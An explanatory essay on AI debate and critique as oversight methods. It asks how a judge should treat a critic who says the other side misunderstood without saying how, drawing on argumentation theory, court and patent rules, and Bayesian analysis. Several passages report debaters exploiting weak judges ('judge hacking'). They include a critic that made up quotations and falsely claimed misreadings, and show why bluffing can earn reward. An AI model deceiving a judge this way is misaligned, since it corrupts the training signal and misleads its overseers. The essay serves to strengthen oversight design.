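# Penalizing Unexplained Claims of Misunderstanding in AI Debate and Critique

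## What it means to claim a misunderstanding without explaining it

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for their supervisors to check unaided. Two systems argue over an answer, and a judge, who may be a person or a less capable model, decides which of them is right. In critique, a simpler method, one system produces an answer and another assesses it. Researchers treat both as forms of scalable oversight, the effort to keep supervision accurate as AI systems become more capable than the people supervising them. Because the judge knows less than the systems do, the quality of the judgment depends heavily on which statements the judge gives credit for. It is a particular problem when a debater or critic says that the other side has misunderstood, or that the matter is more nuanced, but doesn't say how.

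### Why AI systems argue before a judge

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes text, a scoring system rates it, and the training algorithm makes highly rated text more likely. Where there is no answer key, the ratings often come from a reward model, a model trained on human preferences to predict how people would rate a text. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the limits of that ability. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, and they can recognize success at others they can't perform, such as a robot doing a backflip. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. Another system could point out the flaw, but its report may also be flawed, and so may any complaint about that report.

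Irving and colleagues proposed turning this regress into a game. Two systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Their hope rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement narrows the dispute to something the judge can assess more easily than the original question. If Bob had instead said that Alice misunderstood how international travel works, he would have given the judge nothing more specific to assess.

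Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge hears no opponent. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) let the consultant choose which answer to defend, and the judge found it equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Judges followed a debater's wrong choice less often than a consultant's.

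Human judges also seem to benefit modestly from debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it (51.25% before, 48.75% after). Results were mixed when weaker language models served as judges, and some models became less accurate after reading the debate. Even after reading a debate, people were wrong about two times in five, so a debater could often win without being right.

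Much recent work uses a lopsided form of debate in which a proposer gives an answer and argues for it, and a critic assesses or attacks that answer. The judge is typically weak, meaning less capable or less informed than the systems it judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this format on programming and logic problems with five pairings of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Debate clearly beat consultancy in three pairings and made no difference in two. In the three successes, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's words as claims to verify. In the other two, the judge took the critic's disagreement as testimony and checked the answer much less often once a critic had spoken. The researchers warn that five pairings is a small number, but the distinction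 between claims to verify and testimony is useful. If a critic supplies an input on which a program fails, the judge can run it, whereas a bare claim that the programmer misunderstood the problem gives the judge nothing to verify except the problem as a whole, so it can work only as testimony.

The judge's verdict matters beyond the single case because it can become a training signal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) have one model play both "Alice", who solves a mathematics problem, and "Bob", who criticizes the solution. A weaker model, which stays fixed during training, judges the exchange eight times independently. Alice's reward is her share of the votes, and Bob gets the rest. If six of the eight votes favor Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Training then makes the statements that receive more reward more frequent in each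 role. The judge can also be a reward model that predicts the human verdict, which Irving and colleagues proposed using in most debates because they expected human time to be scarce. With either kind of judge, the debaters learn whatever wins, so if the judge makes systematic errors, they can learn to exploit those errors instead of learning to be right. Researchers call this judge hacking.

### "You misunderstood me" and "you ignore the nuance"

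A charge of misunderstanding is a claim that the other side has misread something or missed an important distinction. It can be defensive or offensive, and each form needs different support.

In the defensive form, a speaker answers an objection by saying "you have misunderstood me", which linguists have studied as a kind of denial. Odermatt and Oswald (2026), in *On the plausibility of denials*, separate a full reply into two parts. The first rejects the listener's reading ("I didn't mean X") and the second supplies another ("I meant Y"). In an exploratory experiment, they found that people were more inclined to see the speaker as giving a reason when the reply included the second part. In another, 99 participants read short dialogues and rated the denial and the speaker's good faith lower when the alternative meaning was implausible than when it was plausible.

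A speaker who explains what they meant takes a risk, because the audience can compare the explanation with the original words. Odermatt and Oswald give the example of a 2025 American Eagle advertisement that played on "jeans" and "genes", with a line about jeans passing from parent to offspring. After critics accused the company of promoting eugenics, it replied that the campaign had always been about the jeans. That reply fits the advertisement badly, because nobody inherits jeans in the way the line described. If the company had said only "you misunderstood our advertisement", critics would have had less to check against the advertisement.

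In the offensive form, a critic claims that someone has misunderstood the subject, rather than the speaker, by saying "this ignores the nuance of the issue" or "it's more complicated than that". In *Fuck Nuance*, the sociologist Kieran Healy (2015) criticizes this habit in his own discipline. He objects to people demanding that a theory include some further dimension without explaining how it would relate to the rest, though he doesn't object to subtle distinctions as such. He calls this demand a "holding maneuver", something people do when they have no interesting answer yet. Any theory leaves out detail in order to say something general, so critics can make this complaint about every theory, including the good ones.

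The two forms differ in how much effort an explanation takes. Speakers know better than anyone else what they meant, and can usually say it in a sentence. "By 20% I meant the relative reduction" is about as long as "you have misunderstood what I said". Evidence from ordinary conversation suggests that people find this kind of precision easy. In *The multimodal nature of communicative efficiency in social interaction*, a study of how pairs of people resolve trouble understanding each other, 83.3% of requests for clarification were the most specific kind, in which the listener guesses what the other person meant. These exchanges also took the least combined effort from the pair. This evidence is indirect because it concerns listeners checking their own understanding, not speakers correcting someone else's. Written arguments between strangers may also go worse. The main finding of *Conversational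 repairs on Reddit: Widely initiated but often uncompleted* is that people on the site often flag a misunderstanding but often never finish clearing it up.

A complexity in the subject can be much harder to put into words than one's own meaning. A statistician may sense that an analysis is off, perhaps because the result is too neat or because a similar study once went wrong, and need a day's work to find the reason. So a critic who says "there is more to this" but can't say what may be bluffing or may just be stuck. The missing explanation looks worse in the defensive form, because it is odd for a debater to say "that isn't what I meant" and then be unable to say what they did mean.

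### One drug study, three versions of the charge

Suppose the question is whether a drug has a large benefit, and the evidence is a published trial. The proposer argues that it does, because the drug cut deaths by 20%. The critic disagrees and could answer in one of three ways.

The first is the charge that "this misunderstands the study, which is far more nuanced", with no explanation of what the proposer misread or what is missing.

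The second is a located charge: "this misreads Table 2". The judge now knows where to look, but not what to look for.

The third is a substantiated charge: "Table 2 gives a relative reduction; deaths fell from 5% to 4%, so the claimed large benefit does not follow". Here the critic identifies what the proposer misread, gives the right reading and explains why the difference changes the answer. A fall from 5% to 4% is a relative reduction of 20% but an absolute reduction of one percentage point. Among 1,000 patients, 50 would die without the drug and 40 with it. The proposer's 20% figure was correct, but the proposer was wrong to treat it as proof of a large benefit.

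The third version also gives the proposer something to answer. They might say that ten lives per thousand patients *is* a large benefit if the drug is cheap and safe, and the debate would then turn to side effects and price. The critic could lose that argument. A substantiated charge can still be wrong, for instance if the critic has also misread the table.

Everyday talk has a similar gradation. According to *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, speakers of every language in its sample have three basic ways of signaling that they did not follow. From least to most informative about the trouble and its possible solution, these are an open question ("Huh?"), a question about the part that caused the trouble ("Who?"), and a guess at what the other person said ("she had a boy?"). The parallel is imperfect because someone who says "Huh?" admits their own difficulty and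 invites help, whereas a critic who claims a misunderstanding without explaining it attributes the difficulty to someone else.

Raters of written arguments make much the same distinctions. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of short texts, mostly on philosophical and political questions, rated by a detailed rubric. Under that rubric, a critique that says only "The position does not justify its claims" should generally score zero for strength. Identifying a specific claim in a long text may score higher because it conveys more information, but still not much higher unless the claim is obviously suspect. Giving reasons why the claim is false should score much higher. The rubric also classes a remark about "nuanced complexities", very similar to the drug critic's first sentence, as dead weight unless the critic explains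 which complexities the text misses and why this is a problem.

### Why a debater would use the bare charge

The bare charge against the drug claim is attractive because it is easy to make. It takes nine words, and the critic can write them without having opened the study. Refuting it takes far more work, because the proposer doesn't know which part of the study is supposed to be the problem and must either guess or defend their reading of all of it. If they guess Table 2 and explain it well, the critic can reply that the real difficulty lies elsewhere. The remark also sounds expert. Healy observes that people who point out that things are more complicated can easily insinuate that whoever simplifies is a slightly less sophisticated thinker than they are. A judge who knows little about clinical trials will find this hard to resist, since a real expert might well say the same words in the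 same tone.

Rewarding the critic by its share of the judge's votes adds to the temptation to claim a misunderstanding without explaining it. If the proposer is right and would otherwise win all eight votes, an unexplained claim that flips two of them still loses the critic the verdict but raises its reward from 0 to 0.25. Training can therefore reinforce a move that rarely wins outright. Kenton and colleagues saw something like this in their 2026 mathematics experiments, where quibbling over ambiguous wording in the problems occasionally won the critic some of the votes but seldom a majority. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the prompt. The judge was easily swayed, even though it could read the problem itself. Human debaters also feigned misunderstanding in trial debates in 2019.

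Judges can't ignore every bare charge of misunderstanding, because some are true. The Dutch columnist Naema Tahir once called for abolishing one of the language's two definite articles, and received a lot of abuse from readers who took the column literally. She then explained that it was ironic, but "You misunderstood me" would have been true even without the explanation. *"Those are Your Words, Not Mine!" Defence Strategies for Denying Speaker Commitment* (Boogaart, Jansen and van Leeuwen, 2020) discusses her case alongside less convincing ones, such as that of a Dutch foreign minister who had called Suriname a failed state and later said he had not meant the accepted definition of the term.

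Vague criticism of a subject can be right in the same way. Cooper and colleagues report that some critiques were not fleshed out but pointed toward a good objection that was obvious to the rater, which made it hard to decide how much credit the critic had earned. An honest critic may also see that something is wrong but be unable to say what, or may lack the space to explain it. Kenton and colleagues limited their critic to 150 words because without a limit it beat the judge by sheer length, and they concede that the limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. In the drug case, the proposer did misunderstand what the study shows, so a judge who dismissed the unexplained charge would go on believing in a large benefit that the 20% figure does not establish.

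## Who owes the explanation in argumentation theory and law

Suppose the drug critic says only that the proposer has misunderstood the study. The judge can't use this remark until someone says more, either the critic, who made the charge, or the proposer, who has to defend the original claim anyway. Philosophers of argument and lawyers have long considered which of them should explain, and they mostly put the duty on the critic. They agree less about how much the critic must explain and what should happen if the critic doesn't.

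### Offering a reason comes before winning the point

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two duties. The burden of production is the duty to offer some reason or evidence before anyone has to consider a claim. Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, add that the evidence must be enough to establish the claim if nobody argues against it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge, so the party who bears it loses if doubt remains. The American jurist John Henry Wigmore called it the risk of nonpersuasion, a phrase that *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) applies to ordinary conversation.

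The two burdens can fall on different people. In one of Calegari and Sartor's examples, a woman shot a robber in her house. She has to present some evidence that she acted in self-defence. If she does, the prosecution has to convince the court that it wasn't self-defence. If the court can't tell whether the robber was threatening her or running away, it acquits her.

To apply the test for production to the drug study, suppose the critic says "this misunderstands the study, which is far more nuanced" and the proposer doesn't reply. Even unopposed, the remark doesn't establish a misreading, because the judge still couldn't name anything in the study that the proposer got wrong. The located charge, "this misreads Table 2", is only slightly better, because it identifies the table but not the error. The substantiated charge passes, because its death rates would be enough to show the misreading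 if nobody disputed them. The burden of persuasion matters only once a charge has passed this test, since the proposer may then answer it and leave the judge with two arguments to weigh.

The proposer claimed that the drug has a large benefit and bears the burden of persuasion on that claim, so a critic's failure to give a reason doesn't win the debate for the proposer. A judge who sets the bare charge aside should still ask whether a 20% cut in deaths is enough to show a large benefit, and might notice that the answer depends on how many patients die without the drug. This reduces the worry that ignoring bare charges leaves judges with false beliefs, but it helps only judges who can spot the gap themselves, and a weak judge often can't.

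A critic can also have a good reason but not state it. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) distinguishes the duty to have enough evidence for a proposition from the duty to argue for it in a discussion. A critic who has studied Table 2 carefully but writes only that the proposer misunderstands it has the evidence but hasn't provided it, so the judge can't tell them from a critic who never opened the study.

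### What the burden of persuasion does to a tie

Calegari and Sartor turn the burden of persuasion into a formal procedure, which shows how much damage a bare charge can do if a judge admits it. They build arguments from rules of the form "if these things hold, then normally this follows". One argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts the other's conclusion or any intermediate step, unless the contradicted claim rests on a stronger rule.

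They then label the arguments in two passes. In the first, they accept an argument if they have rejected everything that attacks it, reject it if they have accepted at least one attacker, and otherwise leave it undecided. If more than one labelling fits, they use the one that accepts the fewest arguments. The second pass deals with the undecided arguments. If a party bears the burden of persuasion on a conclusion, they reject the argument for it when they haven't rejected a counterargument that it doesn't outrank, or when they haven't accepted one of its own steps. They reject the argument on the other side only if they have accepted a stronger counterargument or rejected one of the argument's own steps.

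Their main civil example is a malpractice case. A doctor is liable for harm to a patient unless she was not negligent, and she counts as not negligent if she followed the medical guidelines. The patient was harmed, but the evidence on whether the doctor followed the guidelines conflicts. In the first pass, the two arguments about the guidelines attack each other, so both stay undecided. Negligence and liability therefore stay undecided too, and the court can accept only that the patient was harmed. The second pass applies a rule that Calegari and Sartor take from Italian law, under which the doctor bears the burden of persuasion on not having been negligent. Her argument depends on a step that is still undecided, so it is rejected. The court accepts that she was negligent and therefore liable, even though it may still not know whether she followed the guidelines. If the patient had to prove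 negligence instead, the same procedure would find the doctor not liable on the same evidence.

The model covers only the burden of persuasion and does not check whether a party has met the burden of production. It allows arguments without premises, which Calegari and Sartor use to enter evidence such as the conflicting claims about the guidelines. Suppose a judge enters the bare charge against the drug claim the same way, as a premiseless argument that the proposer misread the study. The charge contradicts one of the steps in the proposer's argument, that the proposer read the study correctly. Neither side is stronger, so the first pass leaves that step undecided. The proposer bears the burden of persuasion on the large benefit, and that claim depends on the undecided step, so the second pass rejects it. The nine-word charge wins the debate, and it would have won even if the proposer had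 read the study correctly.

The judge can block this by refusing to enter the charge until the critic gives a reason. The judge could also enter it and put the burden of persuasion for the misreading on the critic, in which case the second pass rejects the charge and the proposer's argument is accepted. Refusing entry is simpler because the judge doesn't have to interpret the charge to weigh it.

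### How the burden moves during an argument

In real arguments, the burden of proof shifts between the sides. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, distinguishes the burden each side takes on at the outset by declaring a thesis from the local burdens that arise with particular moves. The proposer's duty to show a large benefit lasts for the whole debate, while the critic takes on a duty to back up a charge of misunderstanding when making it, on the old principle that whoever asserts must prove.

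People often miss these local burdens. In one of Walton's examples, a member of parliament asks why the government has targeted his constituents with "such savage and unacceptable cutbacks". The minister replies that the government is retraining workers as humanely as it can. This is a decent answer, but it doesn't challenge the words "savage and unacceptable", which the minister could have asked the questioner to justify. Walton cites the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, who compared this kind of mistake to an army leaving a fort it could easily have held and losing in the open field.

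A proposer who answers an unexplained charge by defending their whole reading of the drug study makes the same mistake. They take on the critic's work, and each sentence they add gives the critic something else to attack. It would be better to ask what they misread, but that only works if the judge knows that the critic owes an answer. Otherwise the question may look like stalling. Prakken, Reed and Walton (2005) point out in *Dialogues About the Burden of Proof* that the allocation of the burden can itself be disputed. A debate with a fixed number of turns could easily use them all on that dispute. Courts avoid some of this trouble because both parties can know the rules of evidence before the trial starts.

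A critic might try to escape the burden by asking a question instead of making a statement. Walton and Godden (2005), in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, explain when this works. Suppose someone argues that they must do B because it is the best way to achieve their goal, and a listener asks whether there are other ways. If the listener is only probing, the question carries no burden, and the speaker can reply, "I can't think of any. Can you?" If the listener wants the question to count as an objection, they now have to name an alternative. Similarly, a critic can ask "did you check whether that 20% is a relative or an absolute reduction?" without offering support, and the question also points to the problem. But "Have you even understood the study?" is an assertion phrased as a question, so the critic owes the same support for it as for the plain charge.

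The Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst put similar ideas into a code of conduct for a "critical discussion," in which two parties try to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits. One rule requires anyone who puts forward a standpoint to defend it if asked. Another forbids unclear or confusingly ambiguous wording and deliberate misinterpretation of the other side. A bare charge of misunderstanding conflicts with both rules, because the critic takes a standpoint without defending it or making clear what it is.

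*I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002) describes several ways people evade the first of these duties. One is to personally guarantee a claim, with phrases like "you can take it from me". This works because the other person must then either accept the claim or openly distrust the speaker. A judge is in much the same position when a critic who sounds expert makes a charge without explaining it.

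The same paper includes a test of whether ordinary people share the rule. Seventy Dutch students aged 17 and 18, none with any training in argumentation theory, read 32 two-line dialogues and rated the last speaker's move from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). When both speakers had taken a position and one refused to defend theirs, the students found the refusal unreasonable, though less so if that speaker's position was the status quo or a widely held belief. They made an exception for people accused of something. When Anita told Robert to prove that he hadn't cheated on her, and he answered that he had nothing to prove, they found him about as reasonable as speakers in the ordinary unobjectionable dialogues, which averaged almost 5.7. A proposer accused of misreading a study is in a position a little like Robert's, although Robert can hardly prove that he was faithful, while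 the proposer can at least show how they read the study. The students also rated only how reasonable each move seemed, which doesn't establish who is right.

### Does a critic who only doubts owe anything?

On one respectable view, critics owe no explanation for their doubts, because the proposer made the claim and has to convince them. If critics had to justify every doubt, proposers could assert whatever they liked and demand that critics say what was wrong with it.

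van Laar and Krabbe (2011), in *The burden of criticism*, accept a good part of this. In their running example, Bruce says that a test tube contains no living organism because it contains no phosphorus, and Wilma asks whether he is sure. Her question gives him no hint about what kind of answer would satisfy her. She could have said that arsenic might be doing the work of phosphorus, and then he would know what he had to rule out. Van Laar and Krabbe call a remark of this kind a counterconsideration. It serves both people, since it shows why Wilma's doubt is a tenable one and also tells Bruce how he might remove it.

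Whether Wilma has to explain her doubt depends on what she is doubting. Bruce may always ask her to explain. If she never agreed to the claim she doubts, she is free not to answer, although van Laar and Krabbe think she has a responsibility to share any reasons she is aware of, because the discussion will go better. If she doubts something that both of them took for granted at the start, such as the assumption that all life needs phosphorus, she has to explain herself, and van Laar and Krabbe call a refusal the fallacy of thwarting. If she flatly denies his claim, she has to argue for the denial if he demands it. But if she has only expressed doubt, Bruce commits a fallacy by insisting that she prove the opposite.

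So a pure doubter owes very little. But a drug critic who says "you have misunderstood the study" is claiming that the proposer takes the study to mean one thing when it means another. That claim is false if the proposer has read the study correctly, whereas a critic who says "I'm not convinced that the benefit is large" could be right to be unconvinced even then. *The Ways of Criticism* (Krabbe and van Laar, 2011) treats expressing doubt, taking the opposite view, arguing for that view and raising a specific objection as different acts, and a charge of misunderstanding goes well beyond expressing doubt. By the paper's norms for denials, a critic who makes the charge should have to argue for it on request.

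A defender of the free critic could reply that "you have misunderstood" is often just a rude way of saying "I'm not convinced". That is surely true sometimes, and in those cases the critic can drop the charge and lose nothing. The judge can then treat the remark as a doubt, which gives the proposer a reason to say more but isn't evidence that they were wrong.

*Motivated Doubts* (van Laar, 2014) describes an option between bare doubt and full refutation, in which the critic gives a consideration that explains the doubt without defending an opposite thesis. The drug critic might say, "Few patients may have been dying, in which case a 20% cut would save only a few." This critic hasn't claimed that the benefit is small or that the proposer misread anything, and may not even know the death rates, but the judge now knows to check them. Van Laar stresses that such a consideration is much easier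 to provide than a proof, which matters for critics who have noticed a problem but can't yet demonstrate it.

Critics can also be partly specific. *Criticism in need of clarification* (van Laar, 2013) gives the example of a critic who responds to a claim with "Why? Says who?" The arguer can't tell whether this critic would be satisfied by an expert's opinion, the word of someone in a position to know, or evidence that most people agree. The located charge about Table 2 leaves the proposer with a similar problem.

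The philosopher Marcelo Dascal, in a reply to van Laar and Krabbe, raised the objection that is most awkward for using these ideas in AI debate. He argued that telling your opponent how to answer you makes sense in a cooperative discussion but is self-defeating in what he calls a dispute, where each side only wants to win, so a critic in a dispute can't have a duty to do it. AI debate is a dispute because the training rewards each debater for beating the other.

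Disclosing more can make a debater lose. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2018) discusses a murder suspect whose ID card was found near the scene. He says that someone had stolen it. Pressed further, he adds that he was at a certain facility when the murder happened. Nobody can enter that facility without an ID card, so his alibi contradicts his claim of theft and leaves him worse off than if he had said less. The paper also constructs small formal debates in which a player who reveals every argument loses and one who holds some back wins, along with a case where the reverse is true. Working out what to reveal is computationally hard in general, but a trained debater doesn't need to compute it. It only needs to learn to say little in situations where that has been rewarded.

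Dascal is right that the duty to explain can't come from a debater's own interests, which give it no reason to help the opponent. But Dascal also allows that such a duty can hold inside a discussion with a defined set of rules. An AI debate is one, since its designers choose the rules and the rewards. The critic owes the explanation to the judge, who needs it to reach a verdict. If the explanation also helps the proposer, the critic's case wasn't strong enough to survive an answer, and the judge is better off knowing that.

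### Straw men and courtiers

Accusations of misrepresentation complicate this because each side accuses the other. A critic commits the straw man fallacy by attacking a position that the proposer never took, or never took in that form. Suppose the drug critic says, "The proposer claims this drug will save most patients, but it saves one in a hundred," and the proposer answers, "That's a straw man."

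The critic and the proposer have now both made assertions about what the proposer said. The critic attributed a claim to the proposer and should be able to point to the words. The proposer, who says the attribution is wrong, owes the judge the right version: "I said that the drug has a large benefit because it cut deaths by 20%. I never said it would save most patients." It seems fair to ask the critic first, because the critic introduced the attribution. The order hardly matters in a written debate, since either side can quote the transcript in one line. A proposer who alleges a straw man but won't quote their own words deserves little credit.

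A quotation won't settle the dispute if the original wording was ambiguous. The proposer then has to explain which meaning they intended and why a reader should have taken it that way. Debaters can also fake quotations, as the critic did in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 mathematics experiments when the researchers weakened the judge. So a duty to quote protects the judge only if a person or a simple program checks the quotation against the transcript.

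The courtier's reply accuses someone of misunderstanding a subject because they haven't studied it enough. The biologist P. Z. Myers coined the name in 2006, after reviewers complained that Richard Dawkins had attacked religion in *The God Delusion* without knowing enough theology. Myers imagined a courtier defending the naked emperor by listing learned works on imperial fashion that the child in the crowd had not read. The courtier never says what in those works would show that the emperor is clothed. In the drug debate, someone making this reply would tell the proposer to study biostatistics.

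One defence of the reply is that some critics really are ignorant. Someone who writes about a subject they have never studied may make a dozen mistakes, and an expert could spend a week correcting them. People with limited time reasonably give less weight to outsiders' opinions. Terry Eagleton, in a hostile review of Dawkins's book in the *London Review of Books*, compared reading it to listening to someone talk about biology who knew only the *Book of British Birds*.

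This shows that ignorance can be a good reason to *expect* mistakes, but not that the ignorant person has made one that affects the conclusion. The child, for example, was right about the emperor. The expert needs to name only one mistake that matters, which should be easy for someone who has seen a dozen. Eagleton went further than the courtier. Besides asking which theologians Dawkins had read, he argued that Dawkins wrongly pictures God as a sort of oversized person. Dawkins's defenders could answer that most believers picture God this way, which would give the two sides something definite to argue about. Likewise, a critic who says "the proposer doesn't know the difference between relative and absolute risk" is alleging ignorance, but also specifies the missing knowledge, so the judge can check the claim against what the proposer wrote.

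### Working rules and what they cost the objector

Argumentation theorists can say that a vague critic is at fault, but they can't penalize the critic. *Rules Against Mock-Criticism* (2014) gives a reason to want a minimum standard. If even unsatisfactory rebuttals and refutations counted, every criticism would be answered and every thesis refuted. Courts, patent offices and scientific reviewers have had to set such a standard. Their sanctions are to disregard the vague objection, treat it as waived so that the objector can't rely on that ground later, or order the objector to elaborate.

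Waiver is clearest in American civil procedure. Before a trial, each side may send the other written questions called interrogatories. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 33(b)(4), a party who objects to a question must state the grounds "with specificity", and waives any ground left out of a timely objection unless the court excuses the failure for good cause. Rule 34(b)(2), which governs requests for documents, requires more. The objecting party must give reasons, must disclose whether they are withholding anything because of the objection, and, if they object to only part of a request, must identify that part and allow inspection of the rest. The duty to disclose withholding is clever because it forces the party to reveal whether the objection makes any difference. A debate judge could similarly ask a critic whether the alleged misreading changes the answer.

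Rule 34 has no waiver clause of its own, and many lawyers carried on objecting in stock phrases after its specificity requirement took effect in December 2015. In *Fischer v. Forrest*, a 2017 case in New York, Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck lost patience. The defendants had called requests "overly broad and unduly burdensome", and he asked how they were too broad and why they were a burden. He warned that from then on, lawyers in his court who objected without the required detail would waive every objection except privilege. The requirement had been in force for over a year by then, so it seems that demanding specificity achieves rather little until vagueness costs something. (How large the cost should be is a separate problem.)

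Under Rule 37(a) of the same rules, a party who gets an evasive or incomplete answer can ask the court to compel a proper one. The rule treats an evasive answer as a failure to answer. The side that loses the motion often has to pay the other's expenses on it, which discourages parties from dodging questions and from demanding elaboration of an objection that was already clear enough.

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 103, a lawyer who wants to argue on appeal that the trial judge wrongly admitted evidence must have objected in time and stated the specific ground, "unless it was apparent from the context". According to the official notes to the rule, the objection should alert the judge to the right course and give the opposing lawyer a chance to fix the problem. A lawyer who just says "objection" usually loses the point on appeal, although the higher court may still correct a plain error that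 affects a substantial right.

The exception for context is worth copying. If a witness starts to repeat what a neighbor told her, everyone in the courtroom knows what "objection" means, and spelling out the hearsay rule would waste time. In a debate, "look at the units" may be all a judge needs if the proposer has just added grams to kilograms. That remark is like the half-finished critiques in Cooper and colleagues' dataset that pointed to a good objection the rater could see at once. But the ground has to be apparent to the judge, and a debater could claim that any charge was obvious from context. A weak judge, afraid of having missed something, might go along with it.

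US patent law has a rule against almost exactly this kind of unexplained claim of misunderstanding. When an examiner rejects an application, the applicant may think the examiner has misunderstood the invention. Under 37 CFR 1.111(b), the applicant must reply in writing and "distinctly and specifically" point out the supposed errors. A general allegation that the invention deserves a patent does not comply unless the applicant shows how the language of the claims distinguishes it from the earlier work the examiner cited. An examiner who receives only the general allegation can call it unpersuasive and maintain the rejection, in effect disregarding it. The patent office may give more time to an applicant who made a genuine and nearly complete attempt but accidentally left something out. An applicant who never sends an adequate reply can lose the application.

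Vague criticism has milder consequences in peer review. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main conferences on language processing, gives its reviewers examples of vague comments paired with specific ones. Reviewers should list the missing references rather than just say that a paper lacks them, and say which factor a formula leaves out rather than just call it wrong. Authors can report a review that isn't specific, and the area chair, who weighs the reviews and writes a recommendation, can ask the reviewer to elaborate or give the comment less weight. Reviewers are volunteers, so the organizers can't push them very hard, and much depends on whether a busy area chair follows up.

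These sanctions would not work equally well in AI debate. Disregarding vague charges takes no extra time and leaves the critic free to try again, but it also discards the true ones. Waiver stops a critic from changing the objection once the proposer has answered. But courts use waiver partly because litigants are protecting their own interests, and it seems fair that a party who fails to object in time should bear the loss. In AI debate, the judge needs the objection most. If the critic works out in the last round that deaths fell only from 5% to 4%, a strict waiver rule would punish the critic by leaving the judge with the wrong answer. American courts soften the rule with exceptions for good cause and plain error, and a debate would probably need similar exceptions.

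Ordering the critic to elaborate takes an extra turn but fits the drug case best. A critic who has seen the problem can answer with the death rates, while one who was bluffing has to admit it, repeat the charge in other words, or invent a specific error that the judge can check against the study.

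## What a judge can infer when the explanation is missing

A critic asked to explain a claim of misunderstanding may only reword it, or the debate may have no turns left for the judge to ask. The judge then has to decide how to weigh the unexplained claim. How much the missing explanation should count against the critic depends mostly on how easily an honest critic could have given one.

### A bare charge as evidence

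Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. It compares how likely the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true with how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false. Here the hypothesis is that the proposer misunderstood the drug study, and the evidence is the critic's nine-word accusation.

Suppose proposers misunderstand the study in 30% of debates and critics always notice. A critic who sees a real misunderstanding explains it if possible and otherwise makes an unexplained claim of misunderstanding. A critic who sees none bluffs with an unexplained claim half the time and concedes the other half.

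If critics can explain 90% of real misunderstandings, then 30 of the 300 real misunderstandings in 1,000 debates lead to a bare charge. The other 700 debates produce 350 bluffs. Only 30 of the 380 bare charges are true, so a bare charge should lower the judge's estimate of the chance of a misunderstanding from 30% to about 8%.

If critics can explain only 40% of real misunderstandings, 180 real misunderstandings lead to a bare charge. There are still 350 bluffs, so 180 of the 530 bare charges, or about 34%, are true. The same charge now slightly raises the judge's estimate that a misunderstanding occurred.

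| Real misunderstandings that critics can explain | How often other critics bluff | True bare charges per 1,000 debates | Bluffs per 1,000 debates | Chance that a bare charge is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 30 | 350 | 0.08 |
| 40% | 50% | 180 | 350 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 100% | 30 | 700 | 0.04 |
| 40% | 100% | 180 | 700 | 0.20 |

An unexplained charge of misunderstanding raises the judge's estimate that the proposer misunderstood only if critics who see a real misunderstanding make such a charge more often than critics who see none. Milgrom (1981) proves more generally, in *Good News and Bad News*, that whether one observation is better news than another for every starting belief depends only on how likely each observation is under the different hypotheses. So two judges who disagree about how often proposers misread studies should still agree on whether the charge is good or bad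 news for the proposer, provided they agree on how often each kind of critic makes it.

That is a big proviso, because a judge rarely knows how often critics bluff or how often they can explain themselves. Developers could estimate both rates from debates on questions with known answers, but training would then change the rates. The last two rows of the table assume that critics learn to bluff whenever they have nothing to say. A bare charge then lowers the judge's estimate even when critics can explain only 40% of real misunderstandings.

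Critics have a reason to learn to bluff. In the example, critics who see a real misunderstanding always speak up, so when a critic concedes, the judge's estimate of the chance of a misunderstanding falls to zero. A bluff leaves it at 8%. So if the critic's reward rises with the judge's suspicion of the proposer, bluffing earns slightly more reward than conceding, even when the judge reasons perfectly.

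Model judges seem to reason only roughly like this. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models play the court in old London criminal trials and gave them the evidence in three rounds. The larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with the predictions of Bayes' rule, and the smaller models' beliefs correlated less. But the models were weighing testimony, which is probably easier than noticing that someone has left out a reason.

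Grether's α-β model, one of the cognitive models in that work, can describe a judge who reacts too weakly to evidence. It raises the likelihood of the evidence to a power β, which is below 1 for such a judge. With β at 0.5, the judge in the first row of the table would end up at about 16%, so the bluff would be worth twice as much.

### Silence as the worst case

The example assumed how often critics explain themselves. Economists who study what sellers disclose have asked how much people would *choose* to explain if they knew the listener would draw conclusions from their silence.

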